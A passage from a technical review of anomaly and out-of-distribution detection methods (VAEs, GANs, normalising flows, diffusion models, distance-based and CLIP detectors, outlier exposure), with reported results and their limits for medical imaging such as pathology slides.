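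In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder produces a bell-shaped distribution over possible lists of numbers. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for departing from a standard bell curve. A detector can use the error, the penalty or their sum as its score. The sum is an upper bound on −log p(x) when suitably scaled. VAEs typically produce blurred images, so they make errors at healthy edges and lose fine detail that might reveal a small lesion.

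Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce sharper images. A generator turns random lists of numbers into images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In 2017 Thomas Schlegl and colleagues trained a GAN on healthy retinal scans for a detector called AnoGAN. For each new scan, AnoGAN searches for the list whose generated image is most similar to the scan, and the remaining difference is the anomaly score. The search is slow, so a later version, f-AnoGAN, uses an encoder to estimate the list directly. GAN training is also unstable, and the generator may learn only some kinds of normal image, so healthy patients with less common anatomy can look abnormal.

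*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Digital Pathology Using GANs* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and Lundström, 2021) trained f-AnoGAN on 87,521 small patches of healthy lymph-node tissue and tested it on 9,729 healthy and 9,729 tumour patches. The model's AUROC was 21%, far worse than guessing, because it reconstructed tumour with smaller pixel errors than healthy tissue. A realistic reconstruction of healthy tissue can put the cell nuclei in slightly the wrong places, which produces large pixel errors, while a blurred reconstruction of a tumour may produce smaller ones.

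A score that compared only the number of edge pixels in the original and the reconstruction, not their positions, raised f-AnoGAN's AUROC to 75%. A newer GAN using this score reached 82%. Much of the improvement therefore came from changing the score. But a laboratory with only healthy patches could not have learned from its own data that the pixel score ranked tumours as more normal than healthy tissue.

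*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites a comparison in which VAEs and GANs beat a simple nearest-neighbour method only when the researchers could use known outliers to choose the settings.

### Flows and the house-number result

A normalising flow is a reversible network f that turns images into bell-shaped random noise. It gives an exact density:

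log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here p_z is the density of the noise, and the second term corrects for how much f stretches the space around x, as in Le Lan and Dinh's argument about coordinates. Training raises the average log p(x) of normal images, and at test time one pass through the network gives the score. Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN also give an exact probability, by predicting each pixel from the ones before it and multiplying the pixel probabilities.

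These models can assign higher likelihood to outliers than to normal images, even though they had seemed naturally suited to outlier detection. Nalisnick and colleagues found this when they trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower figures mean higher likelihood. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical house number had a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

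PixelCNN and a VAE also gave higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution images than to images like their training data. So did flows trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, or trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers. Averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. However, a flow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all.

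### Simple images get high likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that the house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. For a restricted type of flow, they derived an approximation in which this smaller variance leads to a higher likelihood whatever the model's parameters. They also raised the likelihood of the photographs by fading them towards grey.

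Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested a broader version of this idea. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at every step. They also measured each image's complexity by its size in bits after standard image compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9, so compressed size alone would have detected outliers about as well as the neural network.

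Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, trace the effect to a simple identity. For images from a distribution Q and a model P,

average of −log P(x) = KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q)

where the KL divergence measures how badly the model fits Q, and the entropy H(Q) measures how varied and unpredictable the images are. Suppose that normal photographs have an entropy of 3.0 bits per dimension and a divergence of 0.4, while house numbers have 1.0 and 1.4. The model fits the house numbers much worse, but their total is only 2.4, against 3.4 for the photographs.

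The repair that Serrà and colleagues proposed is to subtract the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

An image gets a high anomaly score if the trained model encodes it poorly compared with a general-purpose compressor. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Likelihood alone | Corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
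| House numbers (SVHN) | 8.3 | 95.0 |
| Traffic signs | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Celebrity faces | 62.1 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3 | 71.6 |
| Unseen CIFAR-10 (not outliers) | 56.4 | 61.8 |

The correction works very well for house numbers and much less well for CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10. Even the 73.6% may overstate performance, because the researchers compared outliers with the training images, and the last row shows that unseen normal images also scored somewhat high. With a PixelCNN++ model, the corrected AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only 53.5%.

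Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute misleading likelihoods to the background. In their clothing experiment, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood. They therefore trained a second model on copies of the normal images in which they had randomly replaced some pixels, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys the objects but leaves the general background statistics, so the ratio of the two models' likelihoods should depend mainly on the objects. Using this ratio raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 9.5% to 93.1%.

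Their other test is closer to medical use. They trained a model on 250-letter fragments of DNA from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and took the outliers from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood alone reached an AUROC of only 62.6%, partly because it depended heavily on how many of the letters were G or C. The ratio reached 75.5%, with better results for bacteria that were genetically further from those in the training set. This is a useful improvement, but far below the near-perfect results on images of clothes and digits.

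Ren and colleagues trained both models without outliers but used some to choose the settings. For the bacteria, these outliers came from 60 further classes discovered between 2011 and 2016. They report that simulated outliers can be used instead. Both repairs are examples of the density ratio q(x) / r(x) from Steinwart and colleagues' theory, with a compressor or a background model as the reference.

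### What the flows learn

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined the networks' layers to explain this failure. Many flows consist of coupling layers, each of which leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to shift and scale the others. The likelihood is high if the layer can predict the pixels it changes. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any photograph, so a layer can predict a pixel well from its neighbours without learning anything specific to animals or vehicles. Such predictions are also accurate for house numbers, and especially for large patches of one colour.

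When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the flows to assign high likelihoods to one dataset and low likelihoods to the other, the flows separated the two. Ordinary training does not require this separation, because many densities fit the training images equally well and differ only in the likelihoods they assign to other images.

Forcing each layer to pass its information through a narrow bottleneck made the shortcut harder to use. A flow trained on clothing then gave digits lower likelihoods than clothing, but a flow trained on faces still gave house numbers slightly higher likelihoods than faces. Training the flows on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, worked better than the bottleneck. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 features reached an AUROC of 73% against house numbers, and flows trained on features of faces or house numbers came close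 to 100%. Medical flow detectors often use pretrained features too, but these features carry information from the labels used in pretraining.

### Would a perfect model fail too?

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argued in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that high density is the wrong thing to look for. In a standard bell-shaped distribution in 3,072 dimensions, centred on a plain grey image, the density is highest at the grey image. But nearly all random samples land about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away, because there is far more space at that distance, so the grey image itself will practically never occur. The region where samples do land is called the typical set.

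Their test therefore flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. It takes a batch of M images and compares their average score with H, the average on the training data:

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

With the false-alarm rate at about 1%, this method caught 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It caught only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. When Glow was trained on faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR photographs overlapped almost perfectly, so no threshold on the average likelihood could have separated them. Testing in batches is also poorly suited to diagnosis, because a laboratory can't expect to receive ten lymphoma samples in a row.

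The rival explanation is that the models are wrong. Suppose that normal measurements cluster around −1 and +1. A single bell curve fitted to them peaks at 0, where no normal measurement lies. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) uses a simple example of this kind to argue that a badly specified model should be expected to give outliers high likelihoods.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the typical-set explanation requires house numbers to have a real, if tiny, chance of appearing among CIFAR-10 photographs. They find this implausible because nobody would expect to draw a house number from that collection, however long they sampled. On this view, a correct model would give house numbers a density of zero, and typicality tests work when they happen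 to compensate for the model's errors. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) had argued more cautiously that poor detection by likelihood alone doesn't prove the model is badly calibrated.

Zhang and colleagues' argument seems the better one for house numbers, but a subtle disease may really overlap with healthy tissue. They proved that, in that case, an inaccurate model can detect a given kind of outlier better than a perfect one. A hospital therefore can't assume that a generative model that fits healthy scans better will detect more disease.

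### Diffusion models: add noise, denoise, compare

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, engineers mix a normal image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises. The network receives the noisy image and t, and training minimises the squared error of its prediction of the noise ε.

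To check a scan, a typical detector adds noise up to a chosen level, removes it step by step with the network and compares the result with the original. At a noise level of ᾱ = 0.9, the scan keeps 95% of its contrast, so a lesion largely survives the noise and the network restores it. At ᾱ = 0.1, the scan keeps only 32%. The network will probably replace the lesion with healthy tissue, but it may also replace harmless features peculiar to that patient, which then look like anomalies. A detector can repeat the process at several levels and combine the errors, which takes more computing time.

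AnoDDPM, the first diffusion detector for medical images, adds only part of the full noise to an image before reconstructing it. Its noise forms blobs, which disrupt large structures more effectively than noise in single pixels. Later methods add noise to one patch at a time and rebuild it from its surroundings, or first estimate which regions look suspicious and rebuild only those. Liu and colleagues report that diffusion models give the most faithful reconstructions of the methods they review, but warn that these models are slow and may reproduce the lesion too.

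Diffusion models can also estimate likelihoods, but image complexity affects these estimates too. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found a strong effect on the part of the estimate that comes from low noise levels, and proposed another complexity-corrected ratio.

### Scoring the path to noise

Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, skip the reconstruction. They move an image towards noise in five steps, following a fixed rule instead of adding random noise, and record the network's noise prediction ε_t at each step. Up to a scaling factor, this prediction estimates the Stein score, ∇ log p_t(x), which gives the direction in which the image's log-density rises fastest. The method assumes that abnormal images produce different predictions along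 the way. Its anomaly score is

s(x) = ‖Σ ε_t‖^p + ‖Σ ∂ε_t/∂t‖^p

with p = 3. The first term measures the predictions added together, and the second measures how they change from step to step. The detector then fits a smooth curve to the scores of normal validation images and flags any score that is unlikely under that curve. Like the typicality test, it can flag scores that are too low as well as too high.

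The experiment used six datasets: blood cells, skin lesions, colon tissue, kidney cells and two sets of chest X-rays, for pneumonia and COVID-19. The researchers tested each dataset against near outliers, which came from classes left out of the normal data (such as the diseased images in a two-class set), and far outliers, which came from the other datasets. They pretrained one model on colon tissue for colour images and another on kidney cells for greyscale images, and reused both without retraining. The table gives average AUROCs, in percent, for the methods tested on all six datasets.

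| Method | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 56.3 | 35.4 |
| Flow, typicality score | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| Diffusion, reconstruction error | 75.8 | 77.4 |
| Earlier diffusion method using the path to noise | 76.0 | 86.4 |
| New method, retrained for each dataset | 77.8 | 98.3 |
| New method, pretrained | 83.3 | 93.7 |

On the COVID-19 X-rays, Glow's AUROC for far outliers was 9%, which is below chance, so the house-number problem also affects medical images. The new method took 55 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics processor. The reconstruction method, which ran its network 100 times, took 940 milliseconds.

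By the paper's count, the new method led on seven of the twelve benchmarks. Its closest competitor was an energy-based model, which learns a score instead of an exact density and trains on synthetic outliers. That model has results for only four of the datasets, and on those the two methods are practically tied. The pretrained diffusion method, which uses no synthetic outliers, averages 80.9% for near outliers and 97.8% for far ones, compared with 79.8% and 97.9% for the energy-based model. The pretrained method did worse on some tests, reaching only 64.6% on near outliers among the kidney cells and 70.7% on far outliers for the COVID-19 X-rays.

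As with the house numbers, the researchers created these outliers by choosing which existing images to leave out of the normal data. Such tests are useful for revealing failures, because a detector that cannot separate blood cells from skin lesions is unlikely to be safe in a clinic. Good results are harder to interpret, because they show that a detector can recognize images from the particular classes left out, but not how many cases of an unknown disease it would catch. The images were also only 128 pixels across, which may be too small to show the details that distinguish some diseases.

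The pretraining results are promising but hard to explain. In theory, the score compares the Stein scores of two distributions, but a model trained on colon tissue estimates neither when the task is to separate two groups of blood cells. It still reached 89.6% on near outliers among blood cells, slightly better than the 88.6% of a model trained on normal blood cells, which needed about 10,000 images to come close. Pretraining on ImageNet gave only 59.7%, and pooling all the colour medical datasets gave 77.5%. Abdi and colleagues sensibly conclude that the pretraining images should be numerous and similar in kind. However, they needed outliers to rank the options, and a hospital without any would have to trust that the same choice suits its own scans.

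## Experiments with detectors that measure distance between features

A distance-based detector uses a network f to turn each image x into a list of features, z = f(x), and then describes the region where the features of normal images lie. A new image gets a high anomaly score if its features are far from that region. The detector does not reconstruct the image or estimate its probability density. Methods differ in how they train f, describe the normal region and measure distance.

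### Deep SVDD and the risk of collapse

The simplest description of the normal region is a single point. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, trained a network to place every normal image close to a centre c. Their method, Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD), minimises

(1/n) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2)·‖W‖²

where W stands for the network's weights and λ sets the penalty for large ones. The anomaly score of a new image is s(x) = ‖f(x) − c‖². A second version encloses the features in a sphere and lets a chosen share of the training images fall outside it, which is useful if a few anomalies may have slipped into the training set.

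The network can minimize this loss by outputting c for every image, which makes every distance zero and gives a lymphoma the same score as healthy tissue. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. They proved that it can happen if c is learned during training, or if the network has bias terms, which are constants that let a layer produce the same output for any input. They therefore fix c before training, at the average output of the untrained network, and remove the bias terms. This rules out the simplest forms of collapse, but the loss still does not encourage the network to keep features that would reveal an anomaly.

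*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) shows how a normalising flow can avoid the problem. If a flow stretches space by the same factor everywhere and maps normal images to a standard bell curve, then

−log p(x) = ½‖f(x)‖² − log |det ∂f/∂x| + constant

The first term is Deep SVDD's distance, with the centre at zero. The second term is the same for every image, so it does not affect the ranking. However, it grows without limit if the network shrinks everything to a point, so maximising likelihood penalises this collapse.

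Deep SVDD did poorly on natural photographs. Its AUROC averaged 64.8% on the one-class CIFAR-10 test, in which researchers treat each of the ten classes in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) lists 57.5% for a network with random, untrained weights, so Deep SVDD's training added only about seven points.

### Better features from rotation and contrast

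Self-supervised tasks give the network a reason to learn more about normal images. In rotation prediction, engineers turn each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to name the angle. To do this for photographs of horses, it has to learn something about where legs and heads belong. At test time, the detector turns the new image all four ways and checks how confidently the network names each angle r. One possible score is

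s(x) = −Σ log p(r | x turned by r)

A network trained only on images of horses will probably make a low-confidence prediction for a photograph of a ship. A score based on this confidence doesn't measure distance, but later distance methods build on the same idea.

SimCLR's matching of altered copies is a form of contrastive learning. With two copies of every image in a batch, the loss for a copy i whose partner is j is

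−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss falls as copies of the same image move closer together and copies of different images move apart.

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) adds rotated images to contrastive training and treats them as different images from the originals. The network learns to separate the features of an upside-down horse from those of an upright one and to predict the rotation angle. The rotated images serve as outliers, so the detector still needs no outside data. Its basic score multiplies the cosine similarity to the nearest training image by the length (norm) of the image's feature vector, because contrastive training tends to give normal images longer vectors. Low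 scores indicate an anomaly. The full score repeats this for all four rotations and adds the network's confidence in its angle predictions.

Detection performance depends heavily on how training treats rotated images. In the one-class test on CIFAR-10, plain SimCLR reached an AUROC of 87.9%. Treating rotated copies as the same image lowered this to 76.5%, while the full CSI method reached 94.3%.

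Rotation does not suit every kind of image. Textures look much the same at any angle, and in a test on textures, CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR, while CSI with added noise did better. Tissue on a slide has no natural top either, so rotation may not help in pathology. Tack and colleagues suggest choosing the alteration without any outliers, by training plain SimCLR, measuring how well it separates normal images from altered ones, and picking the alteration it separates best. On CIFAR-10, rotation ranked first of six alterations by this measure and also produced the best detector. This is an advantage over methods that need a sample of outliers to choose their settings.

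### Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance

SSD, the method of Sehwag and colleagues, trains SimCLR on normal images and then scores new ones by Mahalanobis distance. It computes the mean μ of the normal features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is

s(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose each biopsy has two unrelated features, both with a mean of 0 among normal biopsies. The first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second 0.5.

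| Biopsy | Features | Squared Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 16 | 4² / 3² ≈ 1.8 |
| B | (0, 2) | 4 | 2² / 0.5² = 16 |

Biopsy A is more unusual than biopsy B by Euclidean distance, but Mahalanobis distance reverses the order. The Mahalanobis ranking makes more sense here because A is only 1.3 standard deviations from the mean, while B is 4.

Sehwag and colleagues found the same pattern in real features, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. The Euclidean distance depended mostly on the directions in which normal features varied most, but these directions were the least helpful for telling the two datasets apart.

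A single mean and covariance have the same weakness as a single bell curve: if normal features form two clusters, a biopsy in the empty space between them can get a low score. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by comparing z with the stored features zₘ of the training images:

s(x) = minₘ ‖z − zₘ‖

Many versions average the distances to several neighbours, so that one odd training image matters less. A drawback is that the detector has to store and search the training features.

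Neither nearest-neighbour distance nor Mahalanobis distance is always better. With the lung-cancer classifier of Kahya and colleagues, nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 80.9% on pancreatic cancers and 78.4% on brain tumours, each at least ten points below Mahalanobis distance.

### How they compare with density models

The table gives AUROCs, in percent, as reported by Sehwag and colleagues and by Tack and colleagues. None of these methods used class labels or outliers in training.

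| Method | One CIFAR-10 class against the other nine | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 58.3 | 2.4 | 52.8 |
| PixelCNN (PixelCNN++ in the last two columns) | 61.8 | 15.8 | 52.4 |
| Glow, corrected for complexity | – | 95.0 | 73.6 |
| Deep SVDD | 64.8 | 14.5 | 52.1 |
| Rotation prediction | 88.4 | 97.6 | 79.0 |
| SSD | 90.0 | 99.6 | 90.6 |
| CSI | 94.3 | 99.8 | 89.2 |

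Results like these led many researchers to prefer feature-based detectors to density models for natural images. Deep SVDD also ranked house numbers as more normal than unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, so measuring distance was not enough by itself. The improvement came with the self-supervised tasks. Deep SVDD's one-class result comes from a much smaller network, so it is not perfectly comparable with the others, but rotation prediction and CSI used the same network as each other.

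In these tests, detectors trained without labels often beat those trained with them. On CIFAR-100 outliers, CSI without labels scored 89.2%, against 85.8% for an ordinary labelled classifier. Sehwag and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance to compare self-supervised and supervised features on sixteen pairs of datasets, and the self-supervised features did better on 56% of the pairs. More unlabelled images also helped. In one test, adding 10,000 to a training set of 5,000 raised SSD's AUROC from 94.7% to 99.4%.

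SSD failed badly, however, when it was trained on ImageNet and the outliers were ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. Its AUROC was 45.2%, compared with 75.5% for supervised features. SimCLR with Mahalanobis distance, which is essentially the same method, also did little better than chance on most of the adjacent outliers in the label blindness experiments. The case for these detectors is much stronger when outliers are different objects than when they differ from normal images in one fine detail.

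Some of the published scores were also too high because of flaws in the benchmarks. Tack and colleagues found that two popular outlier sets contained artefacts from faulty resizing, which made the outliers easy to spot. When they repaired one of these sets, CSI's AUROC fell from 97.5% to 90.3% and rotation prediction's from 89.2% to 77.7%.

### Comparing images patch by patch

A single list of features for a whole image can easily miss a small defect. PatchCore, a method for factory inspection from Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, compares small patches instead:

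1. A network pretrained on ImageNet turns each normal image into a grid of features, with one list for each patch. PatchCore uses the network's middle layers and blends each patch with its neighbours.
2. The detector stores the patches of all normal images in a memory bank M.
3. To save time and storage, it keeps only a small subset, such as 1%. It builds this subset by repeatedly adding the patch that is furthest from those already chosen.
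4. For a new image, it measures the distance from each patch p to the nearest stored patch m and takes the largest:

s(x) = maxₚ minₘ ‖p − m‖

The full method also adjusts the score according to how rare the matching stored patch is. The distances for individual patches show where the defect is.

In a typical setup from *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), each image has 784 patches, so 200 to 300 normal images produce about 200,000 patches. Suppose a defect covers eight patches of an image, each with a distance of 3, and the other patches each have a distance of 1. The average distance is 1.02, which hardly stands out, but the maximum is 3. However, using the maximum means a single odd patch can cause a false alarm. The paper's method averages the distances to the nine nearest stored patches, which makes it less sensitive to any one stored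 patch.

The third step makes a clean training set especially important. An overlooked lesion in a "normal" image will probably be far from every other patch, so the selection is likely to keep it. Later lesions of the same kind would then closely match an entry in the memory bank and get low scores.

Roth and colleagues tested PatchCore on MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of 15 products and materials such as screws, bottles and carpet, and it reached an AUROC of up to 99.6%. Factory photographs show the same product in much the same way, while patients vary far more, so this result is weak evidence of medical performance. The method still transfers easily to medical images. *Towards Continual Visual Anomaly Detection in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes the same steps for them, including using an off-the-shelf network to extract the features.

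### Students that copy a teacher

Student–teacher detectors replace the memory bank with a second network. Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019), in *Uninformed Students*, started with a pretrained teacher T that describes the surroundings of every pixel. They then trained several student networks S₁ to S_M to reproduce the teacher's output on normal images only. On a defect, the students have had no practice, so they should make larger errors and disagree more with each other. For each pixel, the detector combines

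e = ‖S̄ − T‖²  and  v = the variance among the students

where S̄ is the students' average output.

Bergmann and colleagues also used MVTec AD, but measured how well each method outlined the defects, on a scale from 0 to 1. The students scored 0.857, an autoencoder 0.790, a VAE 0.639 and AnoGAN 0.443. A nearest-neighbour method using the teacher's features scored 0.640. Bergmann and colleagues argue that such simple methods do worse because they can use only a small part of the training data. PatchCore's later success suggests that carefully selecting the stored patches solves much of this problem.

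Distillation can fail in the same way as an autoencoder, because a student that learns the teacher's general behaviour too well may copy it as accurately on a tumour as on healthy tissue.

### CLIP: detection without any training images

Pretrained networks can also supply features for whole images. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) reports results for two methods that use such features on the one-class CIFAR-10 test. DN2, which measures nearest-neighbour distance between features from an ImageNet network, reached 92.5%. PANDA, which retrains the network with Deep SVDD's loss and takes measures against collapse, reached 96.2%.

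They also tested CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. CLIP uses a contrastive loss to bring each image close to its own caption, so one can compare an image with any phrase. To look for anomalies among photographs of dogs, Liznerski and colleagues compared each image with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of something". If a and b are the cosine similarities to the two phrases, the anomaly score is

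s(x) = exp(100b) / (exp(100a) + exp(100b))

When b = 0.22, an image with a = 0.25 scores 0.05 and one with a = 0.21 scores 0.73. The detector needs only the name of the normal class, not training images.

| One-class test | CLIP | CSI | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 94.3 | 64.8 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 99.9 | 91.6 | 61.1 |
| Bird species | 97.1 | – | 59.0 |
| Textures | 90.2 | – | 56.8 |
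| Items of clothing | 89.0 | – | 86.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 59.0 | – | 97.6 |

CLIP had the best AUROC on every test except the last, where it did little better than chance and Deep SVDD was nearly perfect. CLIP had probably learned a great deal about birds from captioned web pictures, but little about telling a 3 from an 8. These results are for an early model, but they show that a pretrained detector's performance depends on what its pretraining covered.

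### Removing the class names with ClusterMine

A user may not have a reliable list of names for what the normal images contain. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, find the names automatically. They first group the normal images into clusters by their CLIP features. They then match each image with the closest of about 79,000 nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and let the images in each cluster vote on a name. The winning words form the positive set P and all the others form the negative set N. With the scale turned so that high means anomalous, the score is

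s(x) = Σ_N exp(z·w/τ) / Σ_{P∪N} exp(z·w/τ)

where w is the feature list of a word. An image is suspicious if it matches words that do not describe the normal data.

With ImageNet as the normal data, ClusterMine averaged an AUROC of 94.56% over six outlier sets. MCM, a standard CLIP method that uses the true class names, averaged 92.46%. A simpler version of ClusterMine without clusters, which keeps any word that matches at least a certain number of images, averaged 94.46%. The main benefit of clustering is easier tuning. The simpler version depends on choosing that minimum number well, which is difficult without outliers to test it on, while ClusterMine's results hardly change with the number of clusters.

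WordNet made the task easier because ImageNet's class names come from it. When Adaloglou and colleagues used a different list of about 270,000 words, ClusterMine recovered only 28% of the true class names, down from 76% with WordNet, and its AUROC fell to 92.90%. Adding the missing names to the list brought the AUROC back to 94.10%. The loss is small for everyday photographs but could be larger in a specialised field whose terms are missing from the word list or that CLIP handles poorly.

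The choice of model also matters. With a smaller CLIP model, ClusterMine averaged 80.3% on near outliers, ahead of the 76.7% of AdaNeg, a method that adapts to outliers as they arrive. ClusterMine was well behind on far outliers, with 89.6% to AdaNeg's 96.4%.

### Training-free detection on pathology slides

Kahya and colleagues applied the idea to pathology with ZIO, which uses foundation models pretrained on tissue images and text. For each known diagnosis c, ZIO builds a prototype w_c by averaging the features of the diagnosis's name with those of a single example slide. A new slide with features z is suspicious if its highest similarity to any prototype, max_c (w_c · z), is low. The model needs no further training.

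The two halves of the prototype, names and example slides, make different mistakes. With the two common lung cancers as normal data and pancreatic cancers as outliers, names alone gave an AUROC of 91.0%, example slides alone 94.0% and the combination 96.6%. In another test, the normal slides had one kind of stain and the outliers, brain tumours, had another. Names alone gave 14.7%, far below chance, while example slides alone and the combination both exceeded 99%.

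ZIO did much better than the Mahalanobis detector described earlier. With the threshold set to accept 95% of lung slides, about 105 of the 556 pancreatic slides would have passed as lung cancer, compared with 284 for the Mahalanobis detector. On non-cancerous lung conditions, ZIO's AUROC was above 97%, compared with 72% to 74% for Mahalanobis distance. Rare lung cancers were still harder to detect, with an AUROC of 87.0%. ZIO also worked when the normal data were rare. With seven rare brain tumours as the known diagnoses and 118 other tumour types as outliers, its AUROC was 92.6%.

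Kahya and colleagues gave 40 competing methods the same foundation-model features as ZIO and conclude that ZIO's advantage comes from its design, not from the features alone. However, they passed those features through an additional classifier, of a type designed for images, and applied the competing methods to that classifier. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well Mahalanobis distance would have done on the original features.

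ZIO needs no training, but it is not label-free, because someone has to name each diagnosis and supply a slide of it. This is very little work for a hospital, but the results depend on which slides are chosen. Over 30 random choices, the AUROC on pancreatic cancers had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 7.2 points when the example slides were used without names.

### Does pretraining count as label-free?

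A detector may need no labels from its user but still depend on labels supplied by others. PatchCore uses a network trained on ImageNet's human-labelled classes. Roth and colleagues use the network's middle layers partly because the deepest ones are biased towards those classes. This reduces the labels' influence but does not remove it. Bergmann and colleagues describe a teacher network that learns without any labels, by matching slightly shifted copies of a patch and separating them from patches of other images.

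CLIP's captions are also a form of labelling, as CLIPN's results on cars and food suggested. ClusterMine doesn't require the user to supply class names, but it can recover them only because CLIP has already learned to match words with images. Both methods are "label-free" only if the term refers to labelling by the user.

More seriously, pretraining may have included the anomalies themselves. When dogs are the normal class in CIFAR-10, the anomalies include cats, and CLIP must have been trained on many captioned photographs of cats. For this reason, Liznerski and colleagues call it "at least questionable" whether tests of pretrained detectors are sound. They left DN2 and PANDA out of their ImageNet test because both start from networks trained on ImageNet.

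One defence of CLIP is that its developers looked for overlap between the pretraining data and the test sets, and found that removing it made only an insignificant difference on average. This is good evidence that CLIP had not simply memorised the test images, but removing copies of a particular cat photograph leaves all the other captioned cat photographs in the pretraining data. The detector would therefore still have been trained on captioned examples of the kind of object it is meant to flag as an anomaly.

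The distance-based approach also works without pretraining. CSI and SSD learned from the normal images alone and reached 94.3% and 90.0% on the one-class CIFAR-10 test. Pretraining therefore cannot explain all of the approach's advantage over density models, although it may well explain CLIP's lead over CSI.

A hospital may welcome a foundation model that has already learned from slides and reports of a rare lymphoma, because a detector that uses it may be more likely to catch the next case. But success on that lymphoma is weak evidence that the detector would catch a disease that was missing from the pretraining data. A fairer test would use anomalies that first appeared after the pretraining data were collected, much as Ren and colleagues did with newly discovered bacteria. Such a test is hard to arrange for rare diseases, because doctors described most of them long ago, but easier for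 fraud and network attacks, because new kinds appear all the time.

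## Experiments that add stand-in outliers to training

Outlier exposure (OE) uses images from outside the normal data directly, as auxiliary outliers during training, whereas pretrained detectors learn from such images indirectly. In some experiments OE produced nearly perfect detection, but in others it did far worse than detectors that use no outliers. The difference depends mostly on the choice of outliers.

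### The outlier exposure objective

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, designed the method as an addition to a model's existing training. The model minimises

E_in[ L(f(x), y) ] + λ · E_out[ L_OE(f(x′), f(x), y) ]

- The first term is the average of the original loss L over the ordinary data, where f(x) is the model's output for the input x and y is its class label. If there are no labels, y drops out.
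- The second term is the average of an extra loss L_OE over the auxiliary outliers x′. This loss is high when the model treats an outlier like ordinary data.
- λ sets the weight of the second term. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

For a classifier with k classes, L is the usual −log f_y(x), and the extra loss is

L_OE = −(1/k) Σ log f_c(x′)

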